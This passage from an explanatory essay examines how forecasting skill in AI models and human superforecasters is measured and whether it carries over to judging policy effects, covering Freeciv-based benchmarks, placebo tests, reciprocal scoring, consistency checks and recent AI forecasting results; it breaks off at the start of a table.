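Ezra Karger, one of the superforecasters in FOCUS, later helped build a similar test for AI. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on the Civilization series. Language models read a report on a world at turn 60 and forecast its state at dates up to turn 270. For example, they might forecast whether a civilisation called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

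The researchers then tried two interventions on the saved games, one that switched a civilisation's government to a republic and one that added 500 gold to its treasury. They measured each model's *gain*, which is positive if its forecast made knowing about the intervention was closer to the outcome in the altered world than its original forecast was. The average gain was positive for all nine models, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

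A positive gain doesn't necessarily mean that a model estimated the intervention's effect correctly. Suppose an event has a 50% chance with or without the intervention, and a model's forecast rises from 30% to 40% when the intervention is mentioned. The model's expected Brier score improves by 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03, which is as large as many of the reported gains.

One safeguard is a *placebo intervention*, a change that should make little or no difference. Lee and colleagues tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.5 by adding an empty condition to the questions. The model's Brier score was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with the empty condition, and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. The researchers conclude that the model was responding to the condition's content, not merely to the word "if".

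That seems right, but 0.360 is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The result can still fit with the positive gains, because the gain compares two forecasts for the same altered world. Suppose an event happens there, and a model raises its forecast from 37% to 40% when told about the republic. Its score improves from 0.397 to 0.360, a gain of 0.037, but is still bad. But Opus 4.5 wasn't one of the nine models in the comparison, so its forecasts may have moved in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations that lack the statistical power of a full benchmark.

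They also propose a test that could be more revealing. Researchers could simulate many unaltered worlds and record how civilisations fare after becoming republics on their own. Those civilisations may already have been ahead in technology, so confounding would make the result differ from the effect of a forced switch. Researchers could score a model's forecasts of both results. A model that gave the same answer for both would have failed to distinguish between observing a policy and imposing it. This part of the benchmark is not yet available.

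Across 30 models, rankings on the game's ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench's real-world questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210. Game performance had a similar correlation (0.48) with a general measure of AI capability, so the link with ForecastBench may reflect general ability more than a specific talent for forecasting. None of these correlations includes the intervention questions.

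The benchmark also lacks a useful human comparison. Ten people answered 24 numerical questions in a pilot, and their combined forecasts had an average error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have got by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

### Predicted effects that are too large

A much larger benchmark, also based on Freeciv, measures whether models predict the effect itself. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, created 475 worlds and tested eleven models at up to 1,900 points in them. The models had three kinds of task:

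- Ordinary forecasts, such as how many cities a civilisation will have.
- Inferences about hidden facts, such as which civilisation is most aggressive.
- Predictions of what will change after an edit to the saved game.

The eleven kinds of edit included giving a civilisation money, destroying one of its cities and changing its leader's personality. Each had a matching placebo. For example, the placebo for destroying a large city was destroying a small one, and the placebo for raising a personality trait by 90 points was raising it by 3.

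The researchers calculate a model's predicted effect by subtracting its forecast for the unedited game from its forecast for the edited one. If *d̂* is the predicted effect and *d* is the measured effect, the main score, called Capture, is

Capture = 1 − Σ|*d̂* − *d*| / Σ|*d*|

The sums run over all the quantities that changed, and the researchers cut off scores below −1. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. Suppose three edits change the number of cities by +2, −1 and +3, and a model predicts +6, −3 and +5. Ignoring signs, its errors add up to 8 and the true effects to 6, so it scores 1 − 8/6 = −0.33, even though it got every direction right.

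The table shows the results in the main setting, where the models had access to the whole simulated world. Ordinary skill is the reduction in error compared with extrapolating recent trends. The last two columns show how far each model moved its forecasts on average, in standardised units.

| Model | Ordinary skill | Direction right | Capture | Shift, real edit | Shift, placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
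| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 57% | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 61% | −0.35 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 65% | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 63% | −0.60 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.26 | 60% | −0.57 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 61% | −0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Inkling | 0.22 | 54% | −0.31 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.21 | 64% | −0.61 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
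| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.19 | 64% | −0.58 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.08 | 43% | −0.63 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.03 | 57% | −0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

All eleven models did worse than predicting no effect, and nine scored below −0.3. Luck in the game limits even a perfect forecaster to about 0.39, but it can't explain negative scores, because anyone can score 0 by leaving their forecasts unchanged. An "expert" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, given a manual on the game and calculation tools, scored 0.13 from the same observations.

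The models did better on direction, and all but one were right more than half the time. The exception, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gave unreadable answers, which counted as wrong, to at least a third of the intervention questions. Its readable predictions of a change were right 64% of the time. Li and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew every true effect would get only about 71% of the directions right, because many measured effects were small enough for luck to reverse their sign.

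Even when a model got the direction right, its predicted effect was often too large. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of these predictions were more than twice the measured effect, which makes them worse than predicting no change. Shrinking every prediction by the same factor wouldn't fix the problem, because many were already too small.

The placebo results are the most worrying for anyone who wants policy advice. Most models changed their forecasts almost as much after a trivial edit as after a real one. Li and colleagues attribute this to over-reaction, but the models may also have been inconsistent. The researchers asked about the edited and unedited games in separate prompts, and ran the open models at a setting that makes their answers vary. If a model forecasts 12 cities in one answer and 14 in the other, it appears to predict an effect of two cities, even if the edit had no influence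 on its forecast.

The expert version could coordinate its answers about the two games, and those answers barely changed in response to placebos. But it also had the manual, so this doesn't settle which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by asking each model the same question about the unedited game twice. If a model's two answers differed as much as its answers did after a placebo, the problem would be inconsistency.

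Another experiment suggests the problem isn't specific to the edits. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next studied three other games and wrote itself notes. With the notes, its ordinary forecasts improved and its Capture score on real edits rose from −0.51 to −0.28. But its score on placebos rose about as much, from −0.59 to −0.34, so the notes seem to have improved its forecasts in general without helping it distinguish important changes from trivial ones.

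### Whether better forecasters judge effects better

The eleven models' ranking on ordinary numerical forecasts correlates at about 0.75 with their ranking on Capture, but only 0.27 with their ranking on direction. If we exclude missing answers, the correlation with direction is close to zero. So whether ordinary forecasting skill appears to carry over to causal judgement depends on which measure of causal judgement we use.

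The correlation of 0.75 between ordinary skill and Capture is only limited evidence that better forecasters know more about what the edits do. Capture penalises large mistaken shifts, and the models that moved their forecasts least tended to score best, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A good forecaster may therefore do well on Capture by giving steady answers. General capability is also closely related to both measures, and allowing for it reduces the correlation between them to about 0.3.

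The low correlation with direction is also weak evidence. It comes from only eleven models, and the statistical uncertainty around 0.27 runs from about −0.4 to 0.75. The models' accuracy on direction varied little, so small errors could easily change their ranking. These results give little support for using ordinary forecasting skill as a substitute for skill at judging effects, but they don't show that it is useless for that purpose.

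Changing how a model reasons can improve its predictions of effects while making its ordinary forecasts worse. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions at 30 points in the games, first by reasoning freely and then by writing a program that simulated the world. With the program, its skill on ordinary forecasts fell from 0.34 to 0.26, but its Capture score improved from −0.53 to −0.24. Someone choosing between the two methods by the accuracy of ordinary forecasts would have picked the one that was worse at predicting effects. For the other four models in this experiment, writing a program made both scores worse.

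Li and colleagues also tested the models as advisers, which is closer to how people use them for policy. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next controlled one civilisation and drafted a plan, revised it either alone or after advice from one of four models, and then played it out for 20 turns. Across 36 worlds, advice from Sol raised the civilisation's score by an average of 1.40 points compared with revising alone, and advice from Claude Opus 5 raised it by 1.28. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered it by 0.66, although Kimi was the best of the four at ordinary forecasts.

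None of these averages is clearly different from zero, but the 1.94-point gap between Opus and Kimi is (95% interval 0.55 to 3.54). Li and colleagues suggest that useful advice depends more on inferring hidden facts and predicting effects than on ordinary forecasting. The evidence is stronger for inferring hidden facts, because ranking the four advisers by that skill gives the same order as ranking them by usefulness. Sol gave the most useful advice despite having the worst Capture score. With only four advisers, any of these patterns could be due to chance.

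In one game, Opus, acting as an adviser, corrected a player's mistake about a conditional forecast. The player planned to abandon two undefended cities because it thought their loss was certain. Opus pointed out that the 100% figure was the chance of losing the cities *if the enemy attacked*, and that an attack was not certain. The player spent its remaining gold on a defender and kept both cities. Li and colleagues chose this example afterwards because the advice had worked, so it doesn't show how often advice helps.

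### From a game to real policy

Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that Civilization V resembles the real world in that many causes affect one another, some choices can't be undone, and chance plays a part. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, added that people forecast the real world by simplifying it in their heads, perhaps to something not much more complex than the game. Tetlock thought this was fair, but said that whether better performance in Civilization carries over to reality is "a complicated question".

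The main difference from the real world is that somebody wrote the rules. In standard Freeciv, several of the leaders' personality traits had little or no effect, so Li and colleagues changed the program to make them matter. The correct answer to a question about a more aggressive leader therefore depends partly on their code. Similarly, if a programmer simulated a drinks tax but left out people switching to beer, a forecaster who allowed for switching would lose points despite being right about the real world.

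Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, while drinks companies respond to a tax by changing their recipes and lobbying against it. Lee and colleagues warn that skill in the game may not carry over to worlds with opponents who adapt as people do. Li and colleagues go further, stating that "benchmark performance does not validate policy recommendations for human societies".

Li and colleagues argue that their overall score, which combines all three kinds of task, can stand in for skill at real-world forecasting. It correlated at 0.79 to 0.95 with four real-world rankings, but each comparison included only four to six models. In their comparison on the same models, an index of general AI capability was more closely related than the overall score to three of the four rankings. Those rankings also cover ordinary forecasts, so they can't show whether a model that predicts the effects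 of edits in Freeciv would predict the effects of real policies.

The poor results in the game may not carry over either. Models have learned from a great deal of text about taxes and training schemes, but probably very little about a modified version of Freeciv. In Vivalt's study of economics trials, the newest models exaggerated effects only slightly. She asked them for the effect directly, whereas Li and colleagues subtracted one forecast from another. So the way we ask for an effect may matter as much as the subject.

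Simulations are better suited to testing methods than to certifying advisers. Researchers can generate new worlds whose outcomes can't be in a model's training data, and see whether asking about both branches in one prompt, or averaging many answers, gives better estimates of effects. A method that works in several very different simulations would be worth trying on real policies, though it would still need testing there.

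Placebos don't require a simulator. Someone who wants a model's advice on a drinks tax could also ask it how obesity would change if the city moved the tax office to another floor. The true effect is almost certainly close to zero, so if the model's forecast moves as much as it does for the tax, its estimate for the tax deserves little weight.

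## Scoring the remainder by agreement and consistency

A model that passes a placebo test may still be wrong about a drinks tax. Because nobody can observe the right answer, researchers have tried comparing a forecaster's estimate with those of other good forecasters, or with the same forecaster's answers to related questions.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger and colleagues call the first approach *reciprocal scoring*. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. They then pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median.

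One worry is that everyone could settle on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three agree. If they all give the same answer, whether zero, 100 million or 500 million, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone, so each of the three answers is an equilibrium.

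Honest effort becomes the only equilibrium if we add three assumptions:

- Anna always does the serious modelling, and the others know that someone will.
- The prize is large enough to justify the work.
- Everyone expects people who do the work to reach the same answer.

Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing serious modelling too. However, the argument doesn't require 500 million to be correct. If serious modelling leads everyone to the same wrong number, those who give that number still win the prize.

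The paper also has a more general model, in which forecasters care both about the truth and about the prize for matching others. Each receives an estimate that is right on average, so that estimate is also her best guess of what the others will say, and she reports it. The incentive changes if she thinks the others are all wrong by some amount *b*. If she gives weight *α* to the truth and *π* to the prize, her best report is

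report = honest estimate + *b* × *π*/(*α* + *π*)

Suppose everyone else expects a drinks tax to cut average weight by 2 kilograms because they overlook people switching to beer. One forecaster foresees the switch and expects a rise of 1 kilogram, so *b* is −3. If the prize matters four times as much to her as the truth, she should report 1 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.4 kilograms, which makes the tax look like a success. A larger prize encourages more effort but also gives her more reason to repeat a mistake she has noticed.

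Karger and colleagues address this by recruiting only proven forecasters, whom nobody would expect to be biased, and by using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for facts that a diligent person might find, but less well for a mistaken assumption shared by a whole field, because the 50 chances of noticing it are not independent.

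### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions that would resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, Covid cases in India and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group competed for prizes for accuracy, the second for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

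The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations relative to the lottery group's average. Lower is better. The main measure uses only the central forecast, and the second uses five points across the range each person considered possible.

| Group | Main measure | Second measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scored on accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

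Reciprocal scoring did about as well as accuracy scoring on the main measure (p = 0.40) and slightly worse on the second (p = 0.03), where it achieved about two thirds of accuracy scoring's improvement over the lottery group. It beat the lottery group on both measures.

This is good evidence that people will make an effort without being scored against outcomes, but weaker evidence that the method works on policy effects. Anyone guessing what superforecasters will say about the oil price should start by looking up the current price, because the superforecasters will too, but the effect of a mask mandate can't be looked up in this way. The participants were also trying to match a panel that turned out to be more accurate than they were, whereas two teams of equals can only try to match each other.

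### Thirteen Covid policies

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on real policy questions. Two teams, which had 22 proven forecasters between them by the end, spent two weeks predicting US Covid deaths, first under the status quo and then if the government immediately introduced each of 11 policies and two policy bundles. The estimated effect of each policy or bundle was the difference between its forecast and the status quo forecast.

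The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Some of this agreement was almost inevitable, since anyone should rank a bundle of policies above its parts, and a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people above a ban on gatherings of more than 50. The teams had also read many of the same epidemiological models and news stories.

The baseline forecast resolved, and it was badly wrong. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. That error of about 99,000 was more than twice the largest policy effect in the paper's main results. Combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order was forecast to reduce deaths by just over 40,000 (48,000 in an appendix). The forecast for 2021 was worse. The median was about 110,000 deaths, and the forecasters gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000,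 but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September.

Errors common to both forecasts cancel out, so a wrong baseline doesn't necessarily make the estimated effects wrong. But policies probably save more lives in a worse epidemic, and the forecasters seem to have thought so. For the bundle, the gap between the two forecasts was 48,000 deaths at the median and about 124,000 at the 95th percentile. So the ranking of the policies could be right even if the predicted effects were too small.

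Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later studies. The forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from last, and a study of 114 European regions likewise found restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures. Its results also matched the forecasters' view that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. But the forecasters considered the stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked.

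The paper suggests that the order in its question was stricter than most real ones. That may be true, but if differences in definition can explain a disagreement, they also make the agreements weaker evidence. The researchers chose these comparisons after seeing the forecasts, and the published estimates also contain errors.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else. Seven people gave as a reason that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four said they had expected the other team to be biased, and three said they might have had information that the other team lacked.

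The seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average, which the paper calls minimal. But 15% of a forecast of 280,000 deaths is 42,000, about as large as the biggest policy effect. The estimated effects would be less distorted if people shaded the baseline and policy forecasts in the same direction.

### When good forecasters share a mistake

Suppose two teams each judge 70% of policies correctly, and a given policy is as likely to work as not. If their mistakes are independent and they agree that the policy works, the chance that they are right rises to 84%. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 70%, and their agreement alone doesn't show which case applies.

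Proven forecasters do share mistakes. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. If organisers had paid two panels of superforecasters for predicting each other's answers, someone who answered 50% would probably have earned less than someone who answered 2%. Once the outcome was known, the 50% answer had the better Brier score, but a question about a policy's effect can't be corrected this way.

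Combining forecasts still helps, since the median forecast in that tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But taking a median mostly removes mistakes that differ between people.

The answer also depends on whom the organisers invite. In the same tournament, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about threats to humanity, particularly from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views. Panels drawn from the same group might therefore agree closely with each other but differ from panels drawn from the other group.

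Karger and colleagues describe one response to the disagreement, a proposal by Scoblic and others to identify rival schools of thought about China and score forecasters on how well they predict each school's answers. This would show which forecasters understand the arguments, but not which school is right.

### Agreement between language models

Reciprocal scoring would be cheap to run with language models, but two copies of one model would predict each other's answers very well whether or not those answers were accurate. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) studies a related method for training models to be truthful. It proves that answering honestly is the best strategy if all the models start from the same beliefs, or if the pool of models is large and diverse.

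Assembling a diverse pool of models may be harder than assembling a large one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

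In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *r*,

equivalent number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

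Polling several models can be less accurate than asking the best one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, against 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

Organisers can do better by learning how much weight to give each model. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, put prediction-market questions to 15 models and fitted weights on 160 resolved questions. On 94 later questions, the weighted combination beat every individual model and every simple average. But fitting weights requires known answers, which the remainder lacks, so its weights would have to be fitted on other kinds of question.

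None of these studies tested claims about policy effects. The closest evidence is the benchmark of published economics findings, in which models nearly always predicted an effect, even when the published study had found none. A panel of such models would probably agree that a policy works when it has no effect.

### Checking a forecaster's answers against each other

The second substitute needs only one forecaster. For any two events A and B, the probabilities must satisfy

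P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

Let B be the event that a city adopts a drinks tax, and A the event that its obesity rate is below 21% in 2031. If a forecaster gives B a 20% chance, and A a 60% chance with the tax and a 30% chance without it, then to be consistent they must set P(A) at 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.36.

If she says 50% instead, at least one of her four numbers is wrong, and a bettor can profit from the inconsistency. He sells her, for 50 cents, a bet that pays $1 if obesity is low. He buys it back at her conditional prices, 60 cents if the city adopts the tax and 30 cents if it doesn't. He also pays her 6 cents for a side bet that pays 30 cents if the city adopts the tax. He ends up 14 cents ahead whatever happens, which is the difference between 50% and 36%.

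In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten rules of this kind to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured inconsistency partly by the profit a bettor could guarantee, and compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score on resolved questions.

More consistent models were generally more accurate. Across two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency, the overall correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. Among individual rules, consistency with P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B) best predicted accuracy, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. The rule in the drinks-tax example predicted accuracy much less reliably, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.77.

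A model that answers 50% to everything passes the drinks-tax rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. It fails the other rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. This may partly explain why the other rule was a better guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues also note that more capable models tend to be more consistent and more accurate, and that they tested only a limited selection.

When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to follow particular rules, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. Training for accuracy seems to work better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study in which training models on the outcomes of forecasts also made them more consistent.

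Later studies disagree about how inconsistent models still are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested already handled basic logical relationships reliably. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found frequent violations in a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 with web search. They compared several ways of correcting its forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules about probabilities adding up to one |
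| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving the forecasts to a consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Having an untrained model reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Averaging ten forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | −42% |
| Training a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

Two methods removed every violation, but one barely improved accuracy and the other reduced it. Averaging repeated forecasts improved accuracy more than perfect consistency did. The trained model did best, but its improvement fell to 2.7% without the forecaster's reasoning as input. Its training also used questions with known outcomes, so the result doesn't show that reconciling forecasts would improve estimates of policy effects.

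### Consistent forecasters with opposite views

A second forecaster might agree that the tax has a 20% chance of adoption, but give low obesity a 20% chance with the tax and 40% without it. Her overall probability of low obesity is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.36, the same as the first forecaster's. Both sets of forecasts are consistent, but the two forecasters disagree about whether low obesity is more likely with the tax or without it.

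Forecasters can also agree on every conditional probability and still disagree about what the policy does, as in the mask example. In that example, half of all epidemics had a mandate, and the chance of high deaths was 58% with one and 42% without one. If every epidemic had a mandate, the chance of high deaths would still be 58% in the half that had one anyway, but it could be anything from 0% to 100% in the other half. The overall chance would therefore be between 29% and 79%. By the same reasoning, it would be between 21% and 71% if nobody imposed a mandate.

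The mandate could therefore cut the chance of high deaths by as much as 42 percentage points or raise it by as much as 58. For any yes-or-no policy and outcome, this range is 100 points wide and includes zero, so consistency with ordinary conditional forecasts can never show whether the policy helps or harms.

Narrowing the range requires a causal assumption, and a forecaster's answers can be checked against that assumption too. Suppose a forecaster says that severity is the only common cause of mandates and deaths, and accepts the example's figures for severe and mild epidemics. They must then give a 40% chance of high deaths under an imposed mandate. If they say 58%, they have confused seeing a mandate with imposing one. Paleka and colleagues' ten rules can't detect this mistake because they don't cover imposed policies. A check that did cover them would still pass two forecasters with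 opposite views of masks if they made different assumptions about what leads governments to act.

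## How far accuracy on the checkable parts carries over to policy judgement

When two consistent forecasters disagree about a drinks tax, the obvious tiebreaker is their record on questions that resolved. Using the record this way assumes *transfer*, meaning that accuracy on checkable questions predicts accuracy on the counterfactual claim. That is reasonable if four conditions hold:

- Both tasks draw on the same skills. Predicting next year's soda sales mostly takes a sense of trends, but estimating a tax's effect also requires knowing how shoppers respond to prices.
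- The questions are similar in subject and time span.
- The scored questions aren't just the easy parts of the problem.
- Nobody has trained or selected the forecaster to score well by means that only work on the scored questions.

### What a correlation is worth

Suppose that skill on checkable questions and skill at judging policy effects are jointly normal across forecasters, so each follows a bell curve, with a correlation of *r* between them. If we pick two forecasters at random, the one who is better on the checkable questions is also better on policy with probability

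½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

If we instead pick the best of ten, that person should on average be 1.54*r* standard deviations above the mean on policy, because the highest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

| Correlation *r* | Chance that the better of two is also better on policy | Best of ten, standard deviations above average on policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
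| 0.43 | 64% | 0.7 |
| 0.63 | 72% | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 86% | 1.4 |

These values of *r* are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation for real policy effects. The first two match correlations from ForecastBench-Sim, but those compare models' rankings on ordinary questions in a game with their rankings on ordinary real-world questions.

With a correlation of 0.63, a minister who picks the adviser with the better record will still pick the worse judge of policy 28% of the time. A narrow lead is worth much less. If one forecaster is ahead by *k* standard deviations on the checkable questions, the chance that they are also ahead on policy is

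Φ(*rk* / √(2(1 − *r*²)))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. At *r* = 0.63, a lead of two standard deviations gives 87%, but a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation gives 52%, barely better than a coin toss.

These figures also assume that we know each forecaster's true skill on the checkable questions. If half the variation in scores is luck, a correlation of 0.63 between policy judgement and true skill becomes a correlation of 0.45 between policy judgement and the score, and the chance of picking the better adviser falls from 72% to 65%.

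A correlation also only lets us rank advisers, and the highest-ranked may still be bad. All eleven models in CivWorldBench predicted the effects of edits less accurately than someone who always predicted no effect, so even the best model's estimates would not have been useful.

### Skill across subjects and decades

Forecasting skill is fairly stable on ordinary questions. The superforecasters kept their lead from year to year, and people who predicted one social-science study well tended to predict others well. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

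Policies often take much longer than 300 days to work. The best evidence on forecasts over decades comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

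Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear proliferation but not about borders, though the two subjects are closely related. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. They also beat a baseline that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists in border disputes and secession scored 0.097, against 0.092 for the others. As the time horizon lengthened, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

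The evidence is thin. It comes from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of success, and 65% of all answers were zero.

The study also shows how much a record can depend on a single event. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance on average that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better on nuclear war over the first 25 years, 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. The two groups nearly agreed on the risk over a full century, at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record barely changes that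 estimate.

Older long-range forecasts are even less informative. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a largely unsuccessful attempt to learn from forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, and whether it came true depends on how many users count as wide access. Most forecasts had no probabilities attached, and few could be compared with a simple baseline, so the correct ones might just have been easy to get right.

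The review also notes that most questions in the Good Judgment Project ran for one to six months. The strongest evidence of forecasting skill therefore covers a much shorter period than most policies take to work. Open Philanthropy found that its own forecasts about grants were often imprecise because the factors that mattered most to the decision were too hard or too laborious to define exactly.

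Short-range accuracy may also fail to distinguish between two groups with opposing long-range views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and subject specialists on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the groups were about equally accurate. They had disagreed sharply about the long-run danger from AI, and these results give little reason to prefer either group's view.

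### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led ForecastBench by 0.017 Brier points and projected that models would match them that November. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

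ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and suit a machine that can look up a lot of data. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and more often require judgement about one-off events. By July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of dataset questions, and Cassi's system had also passed them on market questions. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

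Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. In summer 2026, its team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points a year earlier (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The 2026 difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

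An AI system also won the open Metaculus Cup for the first time that September, and others came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautions that results in such tournaments don't establish that AI systems are as good as the best human forecasters.

AI systems have not clearly beaten crowds that bet money or points. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 ForecastBench entrants, including the superforecaster median. On market questions, 442 of them scored worse than the market price they were given, and none beat it by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests.

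There is less evidence on conditional questions, which are a step closer to policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from late 2026, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the post, who were preparing a benchmark, thought models were still behind top superforecasters on conditionals. The test result is second-hand and comes from old models, but it suggests that skill on ordinary questions did not fully carry over even to conditional questions that can resolve.

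The post also describes how an AI system could make causal forecasts. It would forecast the outcome for every combination of the policy and the factors that might influence both policy and outcome, then compare forecasts that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations for each policy choice, which is too many for a person but manageable for a machine. This method extends the remedy of conditioning on an epidemic's severity and has the same weaknesses. Astral Codex Ten says at least one company is trying something similar, but no study shows how well it works.

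### Research, judgement and policy effects

A forecaster can score well by finding useful information or by interpreting it well. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch, separates the two. The researchers built Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 questions from October 2025 with about 15 million saved web pages. They first had each model search those pages itself, then gave every model the same research summaries and allowed no further searching. The table shows the Brier scores.

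| Model | Own research | Same research for all |
| --- | --- | --- |
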